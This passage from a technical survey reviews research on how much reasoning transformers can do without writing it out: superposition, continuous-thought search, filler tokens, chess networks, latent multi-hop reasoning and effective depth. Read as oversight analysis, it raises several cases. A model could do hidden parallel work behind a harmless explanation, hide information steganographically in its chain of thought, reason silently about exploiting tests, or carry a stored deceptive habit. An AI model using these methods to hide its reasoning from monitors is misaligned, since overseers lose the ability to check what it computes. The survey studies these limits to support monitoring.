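compared with a signal of 1. At a width of 8,192, a hundred active features produce interference of about 0.11, which is easy to tell apart from a signal. With 8,192 active features, the interference is as large as the signal.

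Width limits how many features can be present together much more than how many the network can represent in total. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that storing $m$ sparse features may take only about $\log m$ neurons, so the number of features can grow exponentially with width. They cite earlier work in which researchers identified about twelve million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they had probably missed most of the model's features.

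Recording which 100 of a million candidate plans are still under consideration takes about 1,470 bits, a small part of the 131,072 bits in one vector. An independent yes or no for each plan takes a million bits, which no encoding can fit into that vector.

### Computing on superposed features

To search, a model must calculate with its candidates as well as store them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which a network receives $m$ yes-or-no features and must work out, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

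Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron responds only if at least two of them are present. To check a pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Suppose ten neurons are connected to both A and B. If A and B are present, all ten respond and the average is 1. If A and another feature C are present instead, only those of the ten that are also connected to C respond. If only one does, the average is 0.1, which is easy to tell from 1.

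For a fixed level of error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ in the paper's theorem and as $m^{2/3}$ in its abstract. These formulas describe very large $m$. The proof for ordinary inputs uses about $\log^8 m$ neurons divided by the square of the permitted error. For $m = 1{,}000$ features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about five million, so the construction as proved would need more neurons than the obvious method.

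Adler and Shavit proved a limit on any such scheme. They consider networks that compute a chosen list of $m$ pairs. Specifying the list takes on the order of $m \log m$ bits, and the network has to store this information in its weights. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights, so if each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network can compute at most

$$O(n^2/\log n)$$

features. Ignoring constant factors, 8,192 neurons could compute about five million features, or about 630 per neuron. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. The number of features a layer can compute thus depends on its number of weights, which grows with the square of its width.

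Interference makes computation harder than storage, because errors carry over from each layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues handle this by following every computing layer with one that cleans up the features. A network of width $d$ can then imitate a circuit about $d^{1.5}$ wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, but it needs twice as many layers as the circuit because half of them are used to remove noise.

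Both constructions also need sparse features, but they differ a lot in how much the network must grow as more features are active at once. In Hänni and colleagues' deep networks, the width grows with the square of the number of active features. Adler and Shavit's method avoids errors altogether, but the number of neurons grows by a factor of about $v2^v$ for $v$ active features, which is 8 for two features and more than 10,000 for ten.

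Extra width can replace layers. Hänni and colleagues show that one sufficiently wide layer can imitate a sparse circuit of depth $L$, using $2^L - 1$ blocks of neurons side by side. A depth of 3 takes seven blocks, and a depth of 20 takes more than a million. This saves layers but not elementary steps, because adding up the results of $2^L$ times as many neurons takes about $L$ extra rounds of addition.

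The number of dimensions limits how many candidates a model can keep active in one vector without confusing them. It does not cap how many the model considers in total, because the active candidates can come from a much larger pool and other token positions can hold more. A single feature can also represent a whole group of plans, such as all those that begin by contacting a particular person, so the model can reject the group without examining the plans individually.

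### A search frontier in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a continuous chain of thought could search in parallel. Their task gives the model a network of one-way links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and asks which one it can reach. In their construction, the continuous thought after $c$ steps is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

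where $V_c$ is the set of points reachable within $c$ links, $|V_c|$ is the number of those points, and $u_v$ is the embedding of point $v$.

In a graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F, a search from A starts with a thought that blends A, B and C. The second thought adds D and E, and the third adds F. A written chain of thought would have to name one branch at a time, and might follow B to the dead end at D before returning to C.

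Two layers are enough for each step. For each link, the first layer collects both ends at one position. In the second layer, the thought attends to all links that start from a point it already contains and adds the points they lead to. A feed-forward block then removes weak traces of other points and evens out the strength of those that remain. When the search ends, the model checks which destination the thought contains.

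The number of thoughts depends on the length of the longest route, not the number of branches. Width lets the model follow the branches in parallel, but it still takes one thought per link. A route of 16 links takes up to 16 thoughts, or 32 layers of hidden computation, while pointer doubling would need only about four rounds. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer with written steps takes on the order of $n^2$ tokens for $n$ points. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter written method exists.

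They use "superposition" for any blend of several candidates. Their proof gives every token an embedding at right angles to all the others, so it doesn't fit more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions, and the width must grow with the vocabulary. *MUX* (2026) proves a similar result, with continuous tokens from which one can recover both the points reached so far and those first reached at the latest step.

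Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions on puzzles that required three or four links. With continuous thoughts, it answered almost all of them correctly. The same model with a written chain of thought got about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts resembled uneven blends of the reachable points. At the fourth step, links on the correct route received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable links overall. The model therefore followed several branches at once and gave priority to the promising ones.

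### Whether pretrained models follow several paths

Evidence from larger models is much less favourable to parallel search. One way to make an existing language model reason in blends is to feed it "soft tokens", such as the mixture of "bridge" and "ferry" in the previous section. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights. Averaged over eight benchmarks, each model scored 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower with soft tokens than with ordinary sampling.

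They then used nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models to see what happened to the alternatives. They compared the model's next prediction after a full blend with its predictions after only the most likely token and after only the second most likely. The blend and the top token gave almost identical predictions, while the second token often gave a completely different one.

Another test used steps where the two leading tokens had different meanings, and blended them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The logit lens showed signs of both continuations growing over the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's continuation took over and the second faded. The model could apparently begin two lines of thought from one vector but soon dropped one of them.

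*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found the same pattern and a further reason for it. When QwQ-32B, which Wu and colleagues also studied, produces its own blends, they contain few alternatives to explore. Their average entropy was 0.18, equivalent to a choice between about 1.2 equally likely tokens. When a blend did contain real alternatives, these were often prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different approaches to the problem.

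Training a pretrained model to use continuous thoughts did not help much either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four models with the COCONUT method on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of made-up categories. The models scored between 93% and 100%, but removing the continuous thoughts lowered their scores by at most one percentage point. The models had learned to find the answer directly from the question.

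COCONUT's developers interpreted its thoughts on these puzzles as a tree search. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that the leading candidate in that apparent search was already the model's final answer. Cui, Dai and colleagues compared four training methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026). They found that a continuous thought can hold several candidates, but that the models discard some before exploring them properly. Methods that trained each thought to match a written step produced fewer shortcuts but made the thoughts less able to hold alternatives.

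In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests, models trained from scratch, by contrast, relied on their continuous thoughts and gave weight to several possible next points. Width mattered more than depth. The table compares models with about 15 million weights each.

| Layers | Width | Accuracy with continuous thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
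| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

A 12-layer model with the full width of 768 reached 91.2%, so the extra layers were not themselves the problem. At widths of 64 or less, no model with up to 12 layers exceeded 68.3% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' construction may explain this, since it uses separate parts of the vector for the current points and for the two ends of each link. Even for these puzzles' vocabulary of 40 tokens, it would need at least 120 dimensions.

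Small models can therefore learn to search in parallel within a vector when their training requires it, but pretrained models given continuous thoughts show little sign of doing so. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute this partly to pre-training on text, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. Their tests concern vectors that a model passes from one reasoning step to the next, so they do not show whether an ordinary model weighs several options inside a single forward pass.

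### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the clearest evidence of planning inside one forward pass comes from the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and, in one forward pass, gives a probability for every legal move.

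*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined this network without the search. Some of its evidence was causal and came from activation patching, in which researchers run a network on two versions of an input, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. The study concluded that in many tactically complex positions, the network's choice of move depends on some form of look-ahead, which nobody had programmed it to do.

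The result shows that training can produce hidden planning in 15 layers. It is weaker evidence about width, because the researchers followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose unusually complex positions and could not describe the exact algorithm. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and that their findings do not support immediate conclusions about language models.

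### Filler tokens and repeated problems

A user can widen a language model's computation without changing the model by adding tokens to the prompt. Filler tokens have no relevant content, but the model still computes a vector for each of them at every layer. In the 60-layer model, 300 filler tokens add 18,000 vectors, which the model can use to work on parts of a problem. The final position can then collect the results through attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths between $n$ points uses $n^3$ blank tokens in the same way.

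In early tests, language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler, although researchers could train a model to use it on a narrow artificial task.

More recent models do benefit. In tests published in December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them fairly easy, without writing any reasoning. When the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, it solved 51%, an increase far too large to be due to chance. Repeating the problem several times gave about the same gain. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from repetition.

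The gain seems to come from the extra positions, not from a longer prompt signalling that a correct answer was expected. Changing the description of the filler made almost no difference, and dots or meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. It is unclear what the model does with the extra positions. The problems involved a lot of arithmetic, which often splits into parts that a model can work on separately, and filler may help with little else. The extra positions might also let the model try several approaches and use the best result.

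Filler tokens hardly affect serial depth because they are already in the prompt. In the grid from the first section, they add columns but no rows. Adding 300 tokens to a 200-token prompt lengthens the 60-layer model's chain from 4,620 to 4,680 steps, only because attention has more terms to sum. The published bounds don't change because they are calculated for the longest possible context.

Repeating the problem can still help a model use its depth better. Tokens in the first copy cannot attend to anything that comes later, including a question at the end, but tokens in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. In the task designed by Chen and colleagues, the query came after the tables, so the model could not combine lookups in advance. With an extra copy of the prompt for each round of doubling, later tokens would have access to the query and could combine the lookups in pairs.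 In principle, the number of layers needed would then grow logarithmically, rather than linearly, with the number of lookups.

Each token in an ordinary chain of thought also gives the model a position to compute in, whatever the text is about. A model could write a harmless explanation while using the same positions for unrelated parallel work, though its layer count would still limit how many sequential steps that work could include.

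## Answers computed in training and retrieved later

A model that learned an answer in training can retrieve it and skip the steps of working it out, whereas width and extra tokens let a model do more work at each step. In the extreme case, a model would need no reasoning, only a table that lists every possible input with its answer.

### Tables of every answer

A circuit can search such a table quickly by comparing the input with every entry at once. If the input has 40 bits and the answer is yes or no, the circuit takes one step to compare the bits, six steps to check whether all 40 match, and up to 40 steps to merge the results from all the entries.

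| Input | Entries in the table | Steps to search it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $1 + 6 + 40 = 47$ |
| 400 bits | $2^{400} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | $1 + 9 + 400 = 410$ |

With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a 23-token prompt can hold about 400 bits. The search takes 410 steps even if each answer originally took a billion steps to work out.

Without a limit on circuit size, a table of all a model's answers would make a deep model look shallow. On a short prompt, a model that reasons in vectors for millions of steps would be assigned a depth of only a few hundred. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to conclude that a model does no sophisticated serial reasoning just because someone could, in principle, write down all its answers. Both their definition and Redwood's therefore limit circuit size.

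Redwood's limit of $10^{26}$ gates still permits small tables. One of its gates takes 64 bits, so a single gate can hold the whole 40-bit table. Most functions of 400 bits would need a circuit of around $10^{101}$ gates, far above the limit. The cutoff is about 150 bits, or fewer than nine tokens. Sheffield and colleagues think the exact limit matters little, because complexity theorists doubt that a modest increase in width can generally allow a large reduction in depth.

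For ordinary transformers, a complete table wouldn't reduce the depth, because the table's depth grows with the size of the input. At full context, Gemma 3 1B takes in about 38 million numbers, while its own circuit is 4,490 steps deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include the limit mainly for future designs that might be much deeper. They warn that other artificial circuits could get around this limit, and suggest that experts might have to decide which circuits count as reasonable.

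These limits restrict which circuits someone may use to measure a network's depth, not what the network can store. No real model could hold a complete table of answers unless the inputs were very short. The 48 billion layer weights of the hypothetical 60-layer model hold about $7.7 \times 10^{11}$ bits at 16 bits each, which is fewer than the number of answers in the 40-bit table. But a model needs answers only for the inputs that come up, and a circuit with fewer than a billion gates could look up the answer to any of a million stored 400-bit questions in 30 steps.

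Heuristics cover more inputs than partial tables because they also apply to inputs that were not in the training data. A chess player who counts a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five can estimate which side is ahead in any position by adding up each side's pieces. The estimate is sometimes badly wrong, but a model can compute it with few weights and few steps.

In an article accompanying *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues accept that learning largely consists of finding such shortcuts, but they argue that every task has a part that no shortcut can remove and that a model must do when it answers. The size of that part depends on the task, and a depth bound does not measure it.

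### Serial work done before deployment

Training is a very long serial computation, because each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. Sheffield and colleagues do not count ordinary training, because otherwise every model would have an enormous depth. Their bound therefore limits the new serial reasoning a model can do while answering, but not the reasoning that went into its weights.

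Much of that earlier reasoning may have been done outside the model, by the people who wrote its training text or by other software. It can also come from another AI model through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model distilled from a deep one could acquire skills it could not have developed alone. They are especially worried about steganography, which here means hiding information in a chain of thought that looks innocent. They suggest that companies disclose whether they distil from models with high opaque serial depth.

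### Chess without explicit search

Chess shows how much a shallow network can gain from computation done in advance. Chess engines normally search through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could learn the results of this search well enough to play without it.

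They took 10 million chess games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing in total. Their largest transformer has 270 million weights and 16 layers. It reads a position and one possible move, and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the transformer on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

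Redwood's approximation gives this network a depth of

$$16 \times (4 \times 10 + 7 + 17) = 1{,}024$$

steps. A processor running at 3 gigahertz goes through 150 million clock cycles in the 50 milliseconds that Stockfish had for each move. Training the network took 10 million updates in a row, a chain of more than 10 billion steps even if one counts only the forward passes.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also found the full sequence of moves for 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so stored positions cannot explain the puzzle result. The network must have learned something more general about how to evaluate a position.

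The network was still weaker than Stockfish, the engine it learned from. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. Its Lichess rating against other programs was also 2,299, nearly 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the Lichess ratings: people often resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

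Some failures occurred because the network had no plan that lasted from one move to the next. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network could switch between winning plans and never finish the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all five had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from search. The network also didn't receive earlier positions as input, so it couldn't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

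Adding layers did not close the gap. Among smaller networks with the same number of weights, the 8-layer network solved 79.5% of puzzles, the 16-layer network 81.3%, and the 32-layer network 79.5%.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later network, a 15-layer model from Leela Chess Zero, that works without Stockfish's evaluations and chooses its move in a single forward pass instead of one pass per possible move. It won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. By contrast, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026), no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

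A network that plays without explicit search may still do more than recall evaluations. The study of look-ahead in another Leela network, described in the previous section, found that the network's choice of move sometimes depended on future moves. Training can therefore produce both stored judgments and a procedure for calculating new ones, and a chess rating does not measure how much each contributes.

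### Combining two facts

Questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", allow a cleaner test because researchers can control what a model has learned. To combine the facts without a chain of thought, a model must retrieve John Lennon and then use that result to retrieve Yoko Ono in one forward pass. But it may answer correctly only because some training text mentioned Yoko Ono together with the song.

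In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, to teach the models how to do so. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

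The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. The two open models, Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, also assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers taken at random from other questions, so they had not even partly learned to combine the facts without a chain of thought.

A model can use one fact to look up another only if it stores the second in a later layer. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so the wrong order alone could not explain a complete failure. The researchers still trained the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones. This did not help, and neither did training the model to represent the intermediate name, such as Hay, partway through the network.

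How the model had learned the facts made a large difference. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Source of the two facts | Combining them without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt with ten other pairs | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pre-training | About 20% correct |

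Success with facts from the same training document is weak evidence of reasoning. "Russ" appeared shortly before "Showing" during training, so the model may have stored a direct link between them.

The last row is much stronger evidence. In one case, the model learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to answer questions about Scala's creator or release year. No earlier text could have linked the person to those answers. The model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it combined them in roughly three out of ten cases where it knew both. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely do this kind of unwritten reasoning, though unreliably.

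They do not establish why one fact from pre-training makes such a difference. One of their hypotheses for the failures is that a model learns to produce "Hay" and to recognise it as an input, but represents the two differently. Similarly, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models retrieved the intermediate item but often did not use it in later layers.

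### Longer chains in recent models

Newer and much larger models do better, but mainly when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion weights with reasoning switched off. Each question in one set combined up to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" combines two.

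They kept a question only if the model could answer each of its parts separately. They also removed questions that allowed obvious shortcuts, such as a direct database link between two items that were not neighbours in the chain. On the remaining questions, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time. With four or more facts, the models scored at most 12%.

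Even with these controls, the training text may have stated the combined answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) addressed this by filtering out questions whose first and last items were likely to have appeared together in training. It found that models could still combine some kinds of facts well, but their success varied greatly with the type of question.

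Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains. All three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. With six facts, Kimi scored 29%, while DeepSeek and Nemotron did no better than picking one of the 17 final answers at random, which would be right about 6% of the time.

When the prompt used real names instead, scores on six facts rose to between 36% and 71%. The models could then also use what they had learned in training, but real names may have let them guess the answer from what sounded plausible.

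A third test used random networks, so no answer could come from memory. The prompt listed the links among 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two or three links from a starting point. The three models succeeded 9–40% of the time at two links and 12–24% at three. With an average of three links per point, roughly 14% of the points are two links away and 25% are three away. At three links, a random guess would therefore do about as well as these models, but at two links the best model clearly beat guessing. This task is harder than following a chain because the model must choose among branches and check that no shorter route exists.

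Smaller training runs may not produce even the simplest version of this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights after training on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more and included whose birth year each one shared. When asked for the birth year of one of the added people, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

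For oversight, the difference between how well a model reasons with facts from memory and with facts in its prompt matters more than its average score. Balesni and colleagues point out that when a model reasons about how to exploit a test, most of the relevant facts might already be in its prompt. Poor results on trivia recalled from memory could then understate what the model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

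### Recall, method or new reasoning

Suppose a model correctly multiplies two six-digit numbers without writing any steps. The product may have appeared in its training data, or the model may have learned a method for multiplying any two such numbers. If the same calculation is posed in an unfamiliar number system, the model may also have to work out how to adapt the method. An observer often cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

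Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the problem.

| Change | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts that the model learns separately | A stored answer | A stored method for combining facts |
| Random instances from a very large set | Stored answers to most instances | A stored method or heuristic |
| Changed rules | A method that works only under the usual rules | A more general stored method |

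There are hundreds of billions of pairs of six-digit numbers, so consistent success on random pairs would show that the model has a method, but not whether that method takes many dependent steps or a few parallel ones. There is also no sharp line between applying a stored method and new reasoning, since people also solve new problems by combining methods they already know.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, then tested it on kinds of positions they had removed from its training data. On puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, 99.6% of its moves were legal. It completely solved 54.7% of these puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. On extreme boards with up to 15 knights,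 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network had learned rules of movement that applied far beyond its training data, but its strategy depended more on familiar positions.

In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the network's Lichess rating was about the same as in standard chess (1,571 and 1,550). But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that shuffling also hurts human opponents, who rely on remembered openings, but not Stockfish, which searches each position from scratch.

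In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate. The network's rating fell to 1,178. But its input contained only the position and did not indicate that the aim had changed. A fair test of reasoning under new rules has to state the rules and should also check that the model understands them.

Training could store a deceptive habit in the same way. The model could then follow the habit in a few layers without working out again why deception is useful, so a low depth bound would not rule this out. The habit would probably work best in situations like those in training, and adapting it to an unfamiliar situation might still require serial reasoning, which the bound limits.

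## How much of their depth models use

A depth bound counts every layer, whether or not the model needs it for the answer. Effective depth counts only the layers that measurably contribute new computation. Most researchers who have measured it conclude that language models leave much of their depth unused, but the unused share depends heavily on how effective depth is defined, and training can change it.

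### Skipping layers and reading predictions early

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Most of its main results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, run on ten problems from GSM8K.

They began with the size of each layer's contribution. A layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so they compared the length of that vector with the length of the stream it enters:

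$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream before layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The size of a layer's addition is a crude guide to its effect. The stream's norm grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size counts for less in later layers, and a small addition can still decide the answer.

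A more direct test is to skip a layer and see what changes. Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

The bars mark the run without layer $s$. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds the same vector either way, so it does not build on layer $s$. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers added a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Skipping a late layer still changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers seem to adjust the same prediction largely independently of one another.

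In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and looked at the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network, apart from a few near the top, had almost no effect on those later tokens. This suggests that the late layers do not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use.

Skipping one layer at a time can miss work that two layers duplicate, because the other layer still does it when one is skipped. It can also miss a layer that matters only for rare prompts. To reduce this risk, Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect they saw rather than the average. Even so, ten school mathematics problems would probably not reveal a layer that the model needs only for an unusual kind of planning.

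They also used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. These predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, about where the contributions shrank. The logit lens can miss information that a layer holds in a form the output step cannot yet decode. A "tuned lens" reduces this problem by training a small adapter for each layer, but the adapter may perform some of the computation of the layers it bypasses.

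### The same computation in smaller steps

If deeper models used their extra layers for new kinds of computation, their activations should be hard to predict from those of a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a separate linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, more than 1,300 in all.

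Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The researchers conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This is their least secure finding, because it rests on one pair of models. The error also covers the whole vector, so a new computation in only a few dimensions would hardly affect it. A good match shows that two layers hold similar information, but the models may have computed it differently.

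Deeper models do perform better. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance even after they accounted for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which extra layers could help:

- In composition, each layer builds on the results of earlier ones to form more abstract results.
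- In incremental refinement, the layers move the vector along a smooth path, and more layers allow smaller and more accurate steps.
- In ensemble averaging, layers make similar contributions whose errors partly cancel out, as when someone averages several measurements.

A model gets longer chains of reasoning only through composition, where later layers build on the results of earlier ones. A developer could therefore add layers and see better benchmark scores without the model reasoning through any more steps before it writes.

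### One model, several effective depths

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these tests into numbers for the Qwen 2.5 family. They used three definitions of the layer at which a model switches from computing to refining:

- The direction measure takes the layer after which contributions start to strengthen what is already in the stream, instead of erasing parts of it.
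- The distance measure takes the layer where the gap between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum.
- The overlap measure takes the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The table gives results for the base models on GSM8K as a share of all layers. The two smaller models are versions specialised in mathematics.

| Model | Layers | Direction | Distance | Overlap |
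|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of effective to total depth stays roughly stable as models grow, with a slight rise on the last two measures. The number of effective layers therefore grows with total depth. By the direction measure, it rises from 17 in the smallest model to 47 in the largest.

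They then compared these models with versions that had learned to write long chains of thought from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These versions showed no significant increase in effective depth. For the 32B model on GSM8K, all three shares were slightly lower, at 67%, 88% and 92%. The better reasoning therefore seems to come from the longer text and not from deeper computation per token. This would be expected if training rewards a model for writing out its steps, but it is little evidence about a model that developers train to answer without them.

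Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. The distance measure gives the 1.5B long-CoT model an effective depth of 7% on GSM8K, but 75% and 89% on two other sets of questions. This gap is far more likely to come from a fault in the measure than from a real difference in how the model works.

Other definitions give different answers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) counts the statistically distinguishable states that the residual stream passes through. For models with at least 7 billion weights, the count is less than 5% of the number of layers, or fewer than two states for a model with 32 layers. According to the paper, this does not show that such models waste most of their depth. Neighbouring states look alike because each layer adds little to a large sum, but that small addition may be essential.

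*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) replaces each layer with a simple linear transformation and counts the layer as effective if performance drops noticeably. All 12 layers of a 12-layer model counted as effective, compared with 18 of 32 (56%) in a deeper model, which performed better. A deeper model can therefore use a smaller share of its layers and still do more hidden computation than a shallower one.

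### Whether harder problems use more layers

An average says little about a model that keeps some layers in reserve for hard problems. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of layer $l$. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question combined. In multi-step arithmetic, the later steps did not use later layers either. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception to the general pattern. It used all its layers, and it began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. Hu and colleagues likewise found little difference between common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition problems.

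Experiments with more control over the task suggest the opposite. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of one another and asks for one of them. The models write out their solutions, and the solutions in the training data include only the quantities needed for the answer. A model must therefore work out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step, without writing this selection down.

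The table shows accuracy averaged over all the tests, some of which required longer solutions than any in training. The larger models have about twice as many weights as the smaller ones.

| Layers | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Four layers were too few even at a width of 1,920, while 20 layers did well at a width of 576. Most of the gain from adding layers came from the first four extra ones.

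The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict from the activations whether the model treated a quantity as necessary. On problems like those in training, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time before the model had written any of the solution. With activations from early layers, it was accurate for quantities close to the question, and with those from later layers, it also identified quantities several steps away. The model seems to trace the dependencies backwards from the question, layer by layer.

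A classifier can find information that the model does not use, but this one also helped to explain the model's mistakes. When a correct solution included an unnecessary quantity, the classifier had usually labelled that quantity as necessary. The researchers add that a plan with $t$ steps need not take $t$ layers, since one layer might handle several steps, and that a model would need less depth if its training data included the planning as text. The result shows overseers that a model can write out every calculation without showing how it chose them.

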